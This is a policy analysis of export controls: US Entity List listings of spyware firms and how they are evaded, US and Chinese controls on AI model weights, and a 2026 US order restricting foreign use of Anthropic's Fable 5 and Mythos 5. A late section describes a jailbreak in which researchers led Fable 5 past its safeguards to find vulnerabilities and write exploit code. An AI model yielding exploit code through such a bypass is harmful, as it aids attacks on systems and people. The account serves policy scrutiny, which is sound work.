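The State Department said in 2021 that it was "not taking action against countries or governments where these entities are located," as JNS's *US blacklists Israeli cyber surveillance companies NSO Group and Candiru* reported. NSO Group could continue to export Pegasus under Israeli licenses.

A listing also doesn't stop Americans from buying a company's products or investing in it. A separate executive order of March 2023 restricts US agencies' use of commercial spyware, but no similar rule stopped the American firm Integrity Partners from investing in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after BIS listed it. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an Atlantic Council study of the spyware market, called this a "critical enforcement gap." The gap is in the rule rather than its enforcement, because the Entity List restricts exports and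 an investment is not an export.

The harm a listing does depends on what the company needs from American suppliers. A spyware maker needs computers, phones to test on, and a steady supply of software flaws to exploit. It can get the computers and phones through a middleman fairly easily, but new flaws in popular phones are scarcer, so losing American researchers as a source may matter more.

Services are another weak point of the Entity List. In October 2026, The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* described how an Israeli advertising company, Discover-Tech, helped spyware companies infect devices through online ads that the target did not have to click. Starks (2026) reported that the researchers found at least 45 targeted devices at the news network Al Jazeera and linked the attacks with high confidence to Candiru's spyware. Discover-Tech was not on the Entity List, and it had appeared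 on lists of approved vendors kept by Google and an industry association.

Google removed Discover-Tech from its vendor registries and ended its access to Google's ad platforms after the research came out. Adding Discover-Tech to the Entity List earlier might not have ended that access, because access to an ad platform looks more like a service than an export of goods, software or technology. Citizen Lab called for sanctions, which can also cover services.

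### Effects on the companies

The US government and an American court have used several other measures against the same companies, and these work differently.

| Measure | What it restricts | Spyware companies and people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending the party American goods, software or technology | Four companies in 2021, four in 2023 |
| Treasury sanctions | Most dealings with Americans, including investment | Two people and five companies linked to Intellexa, March 2024 |
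| Visa restrictions | Travel to the United States, including by immediate family | 13 unnamed people by September 2024 |
| WhatsApp injunction | Targeting WhatsApp's users | NSO Group, October 2025 |

NSO Group's finances worsened soon after its listing. The rating agency Moody's downgraded it in November 2021 and warned of a growing risk that it would default on its debts. But Apple sued NSO Group that month, and Israel tightened its rules on spyware buyers two weeks later. Lenders had several reasons to worry, so the downgrade does not show the effect of the listing alone.

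NSO Group's later losses in the WhatsApp lawsuit are unrelated to its listing. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. A judge found the award excessive and cut it to $4 million, but barred NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Unlike the listing, the injunction restricts what the company's product may do.

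NSO Group has survived all of this. In October 2025, while still on the Entity List, it confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that Pegasus was used that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests.

In December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO Group had access to data from Pegasus surveillance. The company has long denied having such access (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). If Tusk is right, NSO could have noticed abuse by its customers, which would strengthen the case for acting against the seller.

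Candiru also remains in business, under the name Saito Tech. Intellexa joined the Entity List in July 2023, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on it in March 2024, so only the eight months in between could show the effect of the listing alone. The sanctions reach much further than the listing, so they probably explain more of any trouble the group had with banks or investors after that.

Positive Technologies said the listing made no difference. The Treasury had already sanctioned it in April 2021, and its general director, Denis Baranov, wrote that the company had dealt with the risks of sanctions earlier, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group*. The claim is plausible because the Treasury sanctions were the stronger measure and came first, though a company has good reason to say this whether or not it is true.

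Publicity alone can do serious damage to a spyware maker, as illustrated by two companies that BIS did not list. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, the 2024 edition of the same market study, describes how the Israeli spyware maker Equus Technologies lost customers after Google exposed it in 2017. QuaDream reportedly announced in April 2023 that it was closing, days after Citizen Lab published its findings on the company, although it stayed on Israel's company register. Some of the damage to NSO Group in late 2021 may therefore have come from months of news coverage about Pegasus, and would have happened without the listing.

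### How the market has changed

The Atlantic Council used company registries, court records, leaks and news reports to map who makes, funds and resells spyware. The first edition covered 435 entities in 42 countries up to 2023. The 2025 edition covers 561 in 46 countries up to 2024, including 43 that began in 2024.

Most of these entities do not make spyware. The first edition counted 49 vendors, along with 179 individuals, 95 investors and various suppliers, partners and holding companies. Of the 130 entities the researchers added in 2025, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were vendors. Some had existed for years before the researchers found them. The market appears to have kept growing after the listings, but much more slowly than the increase from 435 to 561 entities implies.

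The number of US investors in the data rose from 11 to 31 in a year, ahead of Israel with 26 and Italy with 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. One of the new US investors, AE Industrial Partners, invested in Paragon, an Israeli company that was not on the Entity List. The Italian government has used Paragon's spyware against human rights defenders. The listings may have pushed some investors from NSO Group toward competitors like Paragon, but a count of investors cannot show whether they did.

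Graham and colleagues also found that the market's main patterns, such as companies changing names and moving between countries, stayed about the same through 2024. Eight listings in two batches had not visibly changed how these companies organized themselves, but this is weak evidence about the listings' effect because nobody knows what the market would have looked like without them.

### New names

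Candiru is the best-known example of a spyware company changing its name. It became DF Associates, then Grindavik Solutions, then Taveta, and by 2020 Saito Tech, without changing its corporate structure.

Candiru's four name changes did not help it much against the Entity List, because BIS listed its other names along with the original, and a company that renames itself is legally still the same party. Candiru may have made the changes to evade reporters and researchers. It cannot have made them to escape the listing, which came later.

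Renaming is also less common than the Candiru story suggests. Seven of the 49 vendors in the Atlantic Council's first edition, about 14 percent, had changed their names, compared with 34 percent of holding companies. The true rates are probably higher, because registries in Israel, India and several other countries publish little about a company's past, while the Czech and British registries show its full history of names and officers.

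An exporter who checks customers against the list can still miss a company that has changed its name. Two Israeli companies in the Intellexa group used to have Cytrox in their names and are now called Balinese and Peterbald. Neither was among the four companies that BIS listed in 2023, and the Treasury had not sanctioned them by September 2024, so an American seller who searched for either name would have found nothing.

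Reuters described the Indian company Appin as a cyberespionage firm that stole secrets from executives, politicians and military officials. Starting in 2014, its parent company, Appin Technology, changed its name several times, eventually becoming Sunkissed Organic Farms. In September 2026, American lawmakers asked the commerce secretary to put Appin on the Entity List, according to Techdirt's *entity list*.

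### New companies

Founding a new company is a better way around the Entity List than renaming an old one. The new company is a separate legal party, so the listing does not cover it unless an ownership rule connects it to the old one.

People in the spyware industry are often involved in more than one company. Founders in the Atlantic Council's data had been involved in 2.2 on average. Former NSO Group employees helped found Interionet, which makes malware for internet routers, in 2015 and QuaDream in 2016. According to Gee (2024), *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, NSO Group's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, swore off spyware after NSO Group was added to the Entity List, but joined old colleagues in several new cybersecurity ventures.

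Registering a company takes days or weeks in many countries, and its founders already know how to build the product and whom to sell it to. To add the company to the Entity List, BIS has to learn that it exists, connect it to spyware, get agreement among several departments and publish a rule.

Most of the delay seems to come before the committee is involved. Candiru had existed for seven years when Citizen Lab published a detailed report on it in July 2021, and BIS listed it less than four months later. Officials can move fairly quickly once they have evidence, and the legal standard lets them act against a party that merely poses a significant risk. They could list a successor before its first sale if they knew about it. But spyware companies work in secret, and much of the evidence about them comes from leaks and victims' phones, which usually means the company has already made a sale.

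BIS could try to track people instead of companies, since the Entity List can include individuals. The Atlantic Council suggested that a spyware export license should name every employee who did important work on the product, so that officials could recognize the same team at its next company. That would make refounding harder to hide, but it would also cast suspicion on engineers who have left for honest work. The 2025 edition has a separate category, "alumni," for cybersecurity companies that share staff and investors with a spyware maker but no known business or similar products. A rule that treated every such company as a successor would restrict some that sell only defensive products.

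### Middlemen

Spyware companies also use resellers and brokers. Documents released by the Mexican government showed that Pegasus reached Mexican agencies through intermediaries, whose contracts appear to have disguised both the product and its maker. Graham and colleagues identified ten spyware resellers in Mexico alone.

Intermediaries can get around a country's licensing rules. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that intermediaries had enabled deals that regional export controls would otherwise have blocked. But most of this evidence concerns sales of spyware to governments, and a company on the Entity List does not have to hide those sales from BIS. The resellers in Mexico had been active since at least 2011, a decade before the listing.

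A company on the Entity List can evade it by getting American items through an intermediary. For example, a broker could buy an exploit from a researcher in Texas, say it was for a security firm in Europe, and pass it to NSO Group. This would be illegal, but the researcher might have no way of knowing. A list of names does not help when the listed company is not named on the contract, so the seller has to rely on the buyer's account, as with an end-use promise.

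Restricting brokers more broadly would also have drawbacks, because some of these firms support legitimate research and defensive work. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a brief on intermediaries, aims for policies that curb abusive sales while preserving that work.

### Researchers and disputed listings

The listings made it harder for American researchers to share information about software flaws with the four companies, according to TechRadar's *US officially blacklists NSO Group and Positive Technologies*. IAPP's *U.S. Commerce Department blacklists NSO Group amid phone hacking allegations* said the listings would ban the companies from working with American security vendors and researchers. That is too strong, because a listing requires a license for exports but does not forbid all contact. An American could still read a listed company's research or receive a bug report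 from it.

But the listing restricts some of the defensive work that the 2017 revisions were meant to protect. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a Positive Technologies product and wants to report it privately to the company. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure takes her report off the control list, but an unpublished report is still subject to the EAR, and the listing covers everything subject to the EAR. She therefore needs a license, which BIS presumes it will refuse. She could publish the details instead, but that would also inform anyone who wanted to attack the company's customers.

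This matters little for NSO Group, whose main product is spyware, but more for companies that also do ordinary security work. Baranov said that Positive Technologies did not know why BIS had listed it. A former US official told Reuters anonymously that the company had helped set up computer infrastructure for Russian cyberattacks on American organizations. If so, BIS had a strong reason to list it, but did not mention this in its public explanation. COSEINC's founder, Thomas Lim, was known for organizing a security conference. BIS published only one sentence about the two companies, so outsiders have very little basis for judging whether it was right to list them.

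NSO Group objected on different grounds, saying that its technologies "support US national security interests and policies by preventing terrorism and crime," and that it would seek to have the decision reversed, Arab News reported. This reply fits the legal standard quite well, because the committee asks whether a company acts against American interests. An administration that valued Pegasus for fighting terrorism could reach a different answer from the one that listed NSO Group in 2021, even if the company had not changed how it chose its customers.

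Politics can also keep a company off the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Until BIS publishes a listing, exporters face no new license requirement, and a company that learns of the plan has time to buy what it needs or move the work to another firm.

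## Controls on AI model weights in the United States and China

The Entity List works only against parties that officials can name. When BIS first controlled AI model weights, in January 2025, it instead restricted models above a certain scale. The control was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office and which mostly dealt with American chips.

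### Entry 4E091

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

Under the US Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an exporter would have needed a license to send these weights to any country. A license exception removed the requirement for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other listed places, mostly US allies. Those companies could receive the weights almost anywhere outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as long as they stored them in a secure data center. If a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a license.

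A French bank could therefore have received the weights at its office in Brazil, while the Paris branch of a Brazilian bank would probably have been turned down. The list left out several friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

The operator of a secure data center had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organization's data, and limit how fast information could leave those machines, which makes the weights harder to copy out. The server rooms could not have windows, and nobody who had worked for the Chinese government or military was supposed to enter unescorted. Developers of closed models rarely give their weights to customers, so in practice the rule would probably have governed where developers kept their own copies and how well they guarded them.

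Neither the entry nor the exception depended on what the recipient would do with the model. BIS's older controls on weapons work and military intelligence still applied, but they do not cover ordinary computer crime. For example, a Polish hospital that wanted to run a closed model on its own servers to help read scans would have faced a presumption of denial. A Danish company that planned to break into the hospital's network could have received the same weights without a license if its data center met the conditions.

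The rule was less strict about employees than the 2015 draft on intrusion software. Permanent employees of companies headquartered in the listed places could work with the weights regardless of nationality, so an American laboratory would not have needed a deemed export license for its Chinese engineers. But it also covered weights that companies produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US controls, so a Canadian developer could have needed an American license to send its own model to India.

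### Published models and the moving floor

Published weights were outside the control, as published software is under the rest of the EAR. BIS also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it takes to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no license, even though it exceeded the control's threshold. A company that was unsure could ask BIS to confirm that its model was excluded.

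Excluding closed models weaker than the best open one was a reasonable way to limit over-capture, since restricting a closed model achieves little when people can download a better one. But it also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could have narrowed the American control by publishing a stronger model. The exclusion also did not depend on how dangerous a model was. The 2013 controls' exemption for widely sold software had the same weakness.

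### Withdrawal, and guidance on use

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It formally did so on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS says the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," so there is no record of which recipients it would have blocked or how they might have got around it.

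BIS took a different approach in guidance it issued the same month as the announcement. It warned that a company may need a license to supply advanced chips, and an American may need one to provide support, if they know that the chips or support will be used to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance relied on existing end-use controls and set no minimum model size.

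The two approaches would have covered different models. The guidance applies to a small model that identifies ships in satellite images for a Chinese military intelligence unit, which 4E091 would not have covered. 4E091 would have controlled a very large closed model that a Chinese retailer wanted for customer service. The guidance does not apply to that model, although separate controls on chips might.

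The guidance seems closer to officials' concerns, but, like a spyware buyer's promise, it does not help if the purpose changes later. For example, a developer can train a general-purpose model with no military customer in mind, and an intelligence service can start using it a year later.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the catalogue divides technologies into prohibited ones, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which are subject to a review that the catalogue does not describe. The ministries took public comments until November 15.

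The draft thresholds are in an annex. Rong Zhihui set out the main ones in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for a Chinese magazine. A technology that met any one of the conditions in a row of this table would be restricted.

| Technology | Draft conditions |
|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10^26 training operations; or at least 2 trillion parameters; or a place in the world's top ten for capability |
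| AI agents | Planning tasks of 20 or more steps; or coordinating 60 or more agents at once; or using 200 or more outside tools, each with minimum success rates |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. The draft uses the same compute threshold as 4E091 but adds tests that the American entry did not have, including some based on training data. It would restrict a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit one trained on the more sensitive "core data", whatever its size.

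Models that are already public would be exempt, as under the American rule. This exemption would remove much of what the thresholds would otherwise cover. Of the three Chinese models that Rong lists as having more than 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have open versions that would be exempt, which leaves only ERNIE 5.0, a closed model.

The two countries differ over models that are not yet public. Alibaba offered a preview of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 through its cloud in July 2026 and promised to release the weights "soon," according to China.com (中华网)'s *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026). Publishing such a model would have required no license under the American rule. The Chinese draft would still require a license to release restricted technology as open source, but the license would be automatic. This should be a small burden for the developer, and officials would learn of the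 release.

### Registration, already in force

The thresholds are only proposals, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register the deal with the ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The duty covers exports that were already under way on October 16.

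China's registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the price and the intended use. China therefore already collects the information that an end-use or end-user control would need, although the requirement to register depends on the technology. Companies must decide for themselves whether they have to register, so they face the same classification problem that British and American researchers faced in 2015.

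The rule on foreign ownership would apply to cases like Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be acquired by Meta, but Chinese officials blocked the takeover in April 2026. Rong thinks the case heavily influenced the new policy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that China sees as vital to its competition with the United States. The ministry's spokesperson said the draft was not aimed at any country.

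If China mainly wants the draft rule to keep valuable technology at home, then refusing a harmless foreign buyer serves the rule's purpose and is not over-capture.

### AI for hacking

Part of the draft concerns dangerous users. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by Xinhua (新华网), the spokesperson said that China would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and mutating it (rewriting it so that security software no longer recognizes it). The spokesperson warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and of the technology reaching "non-state actors or malicious entities." AI technology that helps people find vulnerabilities would be restricted, so a company could still export it with permission.

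Treating the discovery of flaws differently from the creation of malware is sensible up to a point, since finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it, and defenders have less use for new malware. But an antivirus company may want to produce altered versions of a virus to check that its product still catches them. Officials could license a sale for that purpose under Wassenaar's controls, but not under the Chinese prohibition.

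For vulnerability discovery, the draft resembles the 2013 controls before their 2017 revision, because it does not distinguish defenders from attackers. The spokesperson's list of situations that would get automatic licenses included open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards, but not defensive security. An official reviewing an application could still consider the buyer's purpose.

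### Using a model without receiving it

The spokesperson also said that an export occurs only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface is not. A Chinese company that installs the model in its own cloud abroad would need a license but could get an automatic one.

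This would benefit most foreign users and the companies that serve them, but the people the draft is meant to stop could also keep using a restricted model over the internet. A foreign hospital that has to keep patient records on its own machines would need a license for a local copy of ERNIE 5.0, while a criminal could use the model online by opening an account. The provider might notice and block the account, but the export rules would not require it to check.

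The draft also exempts "lightweight" deployment on local devices, such as a reduced version of a model that runs on a phone. This exemption does not quite fit the principle, because the user does receive weights, though presumably for a weaker model than the one on the company's servers.

The spokesperson's answer was about restricted models. It did not settle whether a company could offer foreigners hosted access to the prohibited malware technology.

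### A number instead of a description

Security researchers and officials spent years arguing over phrases such as "specially designed" and "standard execution path" in the 2013 definition of intrusion software. A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments because a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, and no one has to guess what a future customer might do.

The number of operations used to train a model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in training. By this method, a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 to train on 40 trillion, which is above it.

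Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would take only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. That is well under the compute threshold in both countries, but China's draft would still restrict the model because of its parameter count.

Neither is a measure of danger. Suppose a weather service spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a closed model that forecasts storms and can do nothing else. It would be over the line, although it could not help anyone break into a computer. On the other side, Rong points out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to meet China's parameter test, yet ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. The draft's ranking test would catch a closed model like it. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself is exempt because its weights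 are public.)

A ranking, however, is much less clear than a number. Rankings differ in what they measure, and a model can drop out of the top ten because competitors released better ones. Its developer would then need no license under that test, even though the model is as capable as before. Success rates for agents have a similar problem, since an agent that completes 90 percent of easy tasks may complete a much smaller share of hard ones.

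Developers can also evade thresholds by stopping training just below them, or by training a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's abilities with much less computing. Under the American rule for weights produced abroad, a controlled model remained controlled after further training or compression. A small model trained from scratch on a large one's answers is harder to deal with, because whether it is controlled depends on whether the rule counts the computing that went into the large model.

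## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government required a license before foreigners could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. It thus treated the online use of a model as an export, unlike China's draft four months later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful.

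### From release to shutdown and back

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

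An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Because the requirement included deemed exports, it applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

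Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its technical staff then met with officials almost every day. Lutnick relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 in a second letter on June 26, and the department lifted it for both models on June 30.

| Dates in 2026 | License requirement | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
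|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | None | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | All foreign persons, for both models | None | None |
| June 26–30 | As before, except for approved recipients of Mythos 5 | None | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | None | General public | A set of US organizations, with others under discussion |

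Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, although no license requirement remained.

### A military-intelligence rule for everyone

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was § 744.22, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item to a military-intelligence use or user in China, Russia or one of several other countries. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

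Lutnick's letter dropped both the military purpose and the list of countries in § 744.22. It applied equally to a novelist in Toronto and a GRU officer, because both are foreign persons. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using the section to restrict every foreign person.

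A practical argument for the wider rule is that a ban on users in a few countries would mostly stop people who tell the truth about where they are. A GRU officer who wants to use a hosted model will not register from Moscow under his own name, but he could claim to be American as easily as Canadian. If Anthropic had asked each user to state a nationality, honest foreigners would have lost access and the officer would have kept his. Only the shutdown for all users, which Lutnick had not ordered, prevented this.

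The letter's license requirement also didn't apply to American criminals, even those who wanted to break into hospitals' computer systems, though it did apply to Canadians who wanted to protect those systems.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, answered part of this at a July hearing, saying that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). By comparison, BIS needed a majority vote of an interagency committee to put NSO Group on the Entity List, and it published a reason.

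### Who lost access

The restriction reached too far, partly because of the letter itself and partly because Anthropic could not apply it selectively. Americans lost both models only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners, and better identity checks would have let them keep access.

Such checks would have helped Legion LegalTech less. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's legal complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." With perfect checks, Legion's American staff could have kept using Fable 5, but its Canadian developers would have needed a license to work on the company's product.

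The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also lost access while it was evaluating both models. The order therefore stopped an allied government from looking for the kind of weakness that had led the US to issue it.

Anthropic's foreign staff were a similar case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that a ban on them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimated that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born and concluded that such a rule locks out most of their engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule did not cover. Still, the order was stricter on staff than the Diffusion Rule,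 which the same administration had abandoned as too burdensome. The Diffusion Rule would have let Anthropic's permanent employees work with controlled weights whatever their nationality.

Competitors abroad quickly took advantage of the shutdown. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and told businesses they could install it on machines they controlled. On June 14, the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to American policy. The timing suggests that the order influenced the advertising more than the models, since training and testing a leading model takes much longer than a few days.

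The effect on customers' plans may last longer. A Congressional Research Service report of July 31, summarized by MeriTalk, found that the shutdown had renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American AI. A foreign company that loses Fable 5 can switch to another American model, but it can't be sure the Commerce Department won't restrict that one too.

### A list of approved recipients

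The June 26 letter replaced the nationality test for some users of Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to the "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

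The June 26 letter worked like the Entity List in reverse. An exporter may generally deal with anyone whom BIS has not put on the Entity List, but under the letter Anthropic still needed a license for foreign users unless the government had named their employer. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an American bank on the government's list but not at a bank in Paris. Judging users by their employer rather than their nationality makes some sense, because a bank knows its staff, can monitor how they use the model and has a good deal to lose if one of them misuses it.

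Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." He wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found suitable safeguards in place, but the published parts of the letter include no criteria for qualifying. A hospital left off the list would not have known whether officials had rejected it or never considered it.

The list did not help Legion, which used Fable 5, because the letter left the restrictions on that model in place. For four days, the government allowed some organizations to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while no foreigner could use Fable 5, which had more. That order of release is reasonable if who receives a model matters more than its safeguards, but it did not help a small company that had never had reason to join a security program.

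Semafor also reported that American officials were worried because Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. BIS could have addressed that worry with a letter about that one partner, without affecting Canadian programmers or British testers.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the result had the "operability of a cyber weapon." According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

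The government published no technical evidence for this. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It mentions only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's later post also acknowledges the exploit code.

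Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a hacker could have got what Amazon obtained from other models throughout the shutdown, including Kimi, which the license requirement on Anthropic did not affect.

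The tests came from the company with the most to gain from them, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, "not cutting-edge". A more serious limitation is that the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and somebody had bypassed part of them within three days. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing those abilities were close.

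Anthropic answers that a narrow jailbreak does not imply a broad one. Before release, its own teams, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company expects someone to find one eventually. It also says CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's reliance on the same office, unless CAISI changed its assessment after the letter.

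On the public evidence, Amazon's findings alone did not justify withdrawing the models. The government's stronger argument was about future jailbreaks, but that argument applies to any powerful model with imperfect safeguards. Rasser proposes a graded response, in which a narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order.

### Whether hosted access is an export

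The license requirement was lawful only if letting someone use Fable 5 counts as exporting it. BIS had suggested otherwise in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website.

A control on the weights would have been easier to defend, but customers never receive the weights, so it would have affected almost no one except Anthropic's foreign engineers.

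For users inside the United States, the government has to show a "release" of technology or source code, because the deemed export rule covers only releases. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

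The government could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the compiled form of a program. Although such reconstruction is possible but laborious, BIS excludes object code from the deemed export rule.

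The comparison works for a foreigner in Texas but less well for one in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. Distillation is still a poor reason to restrict every user. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is not copying the model, and Anthropic could look for the few accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

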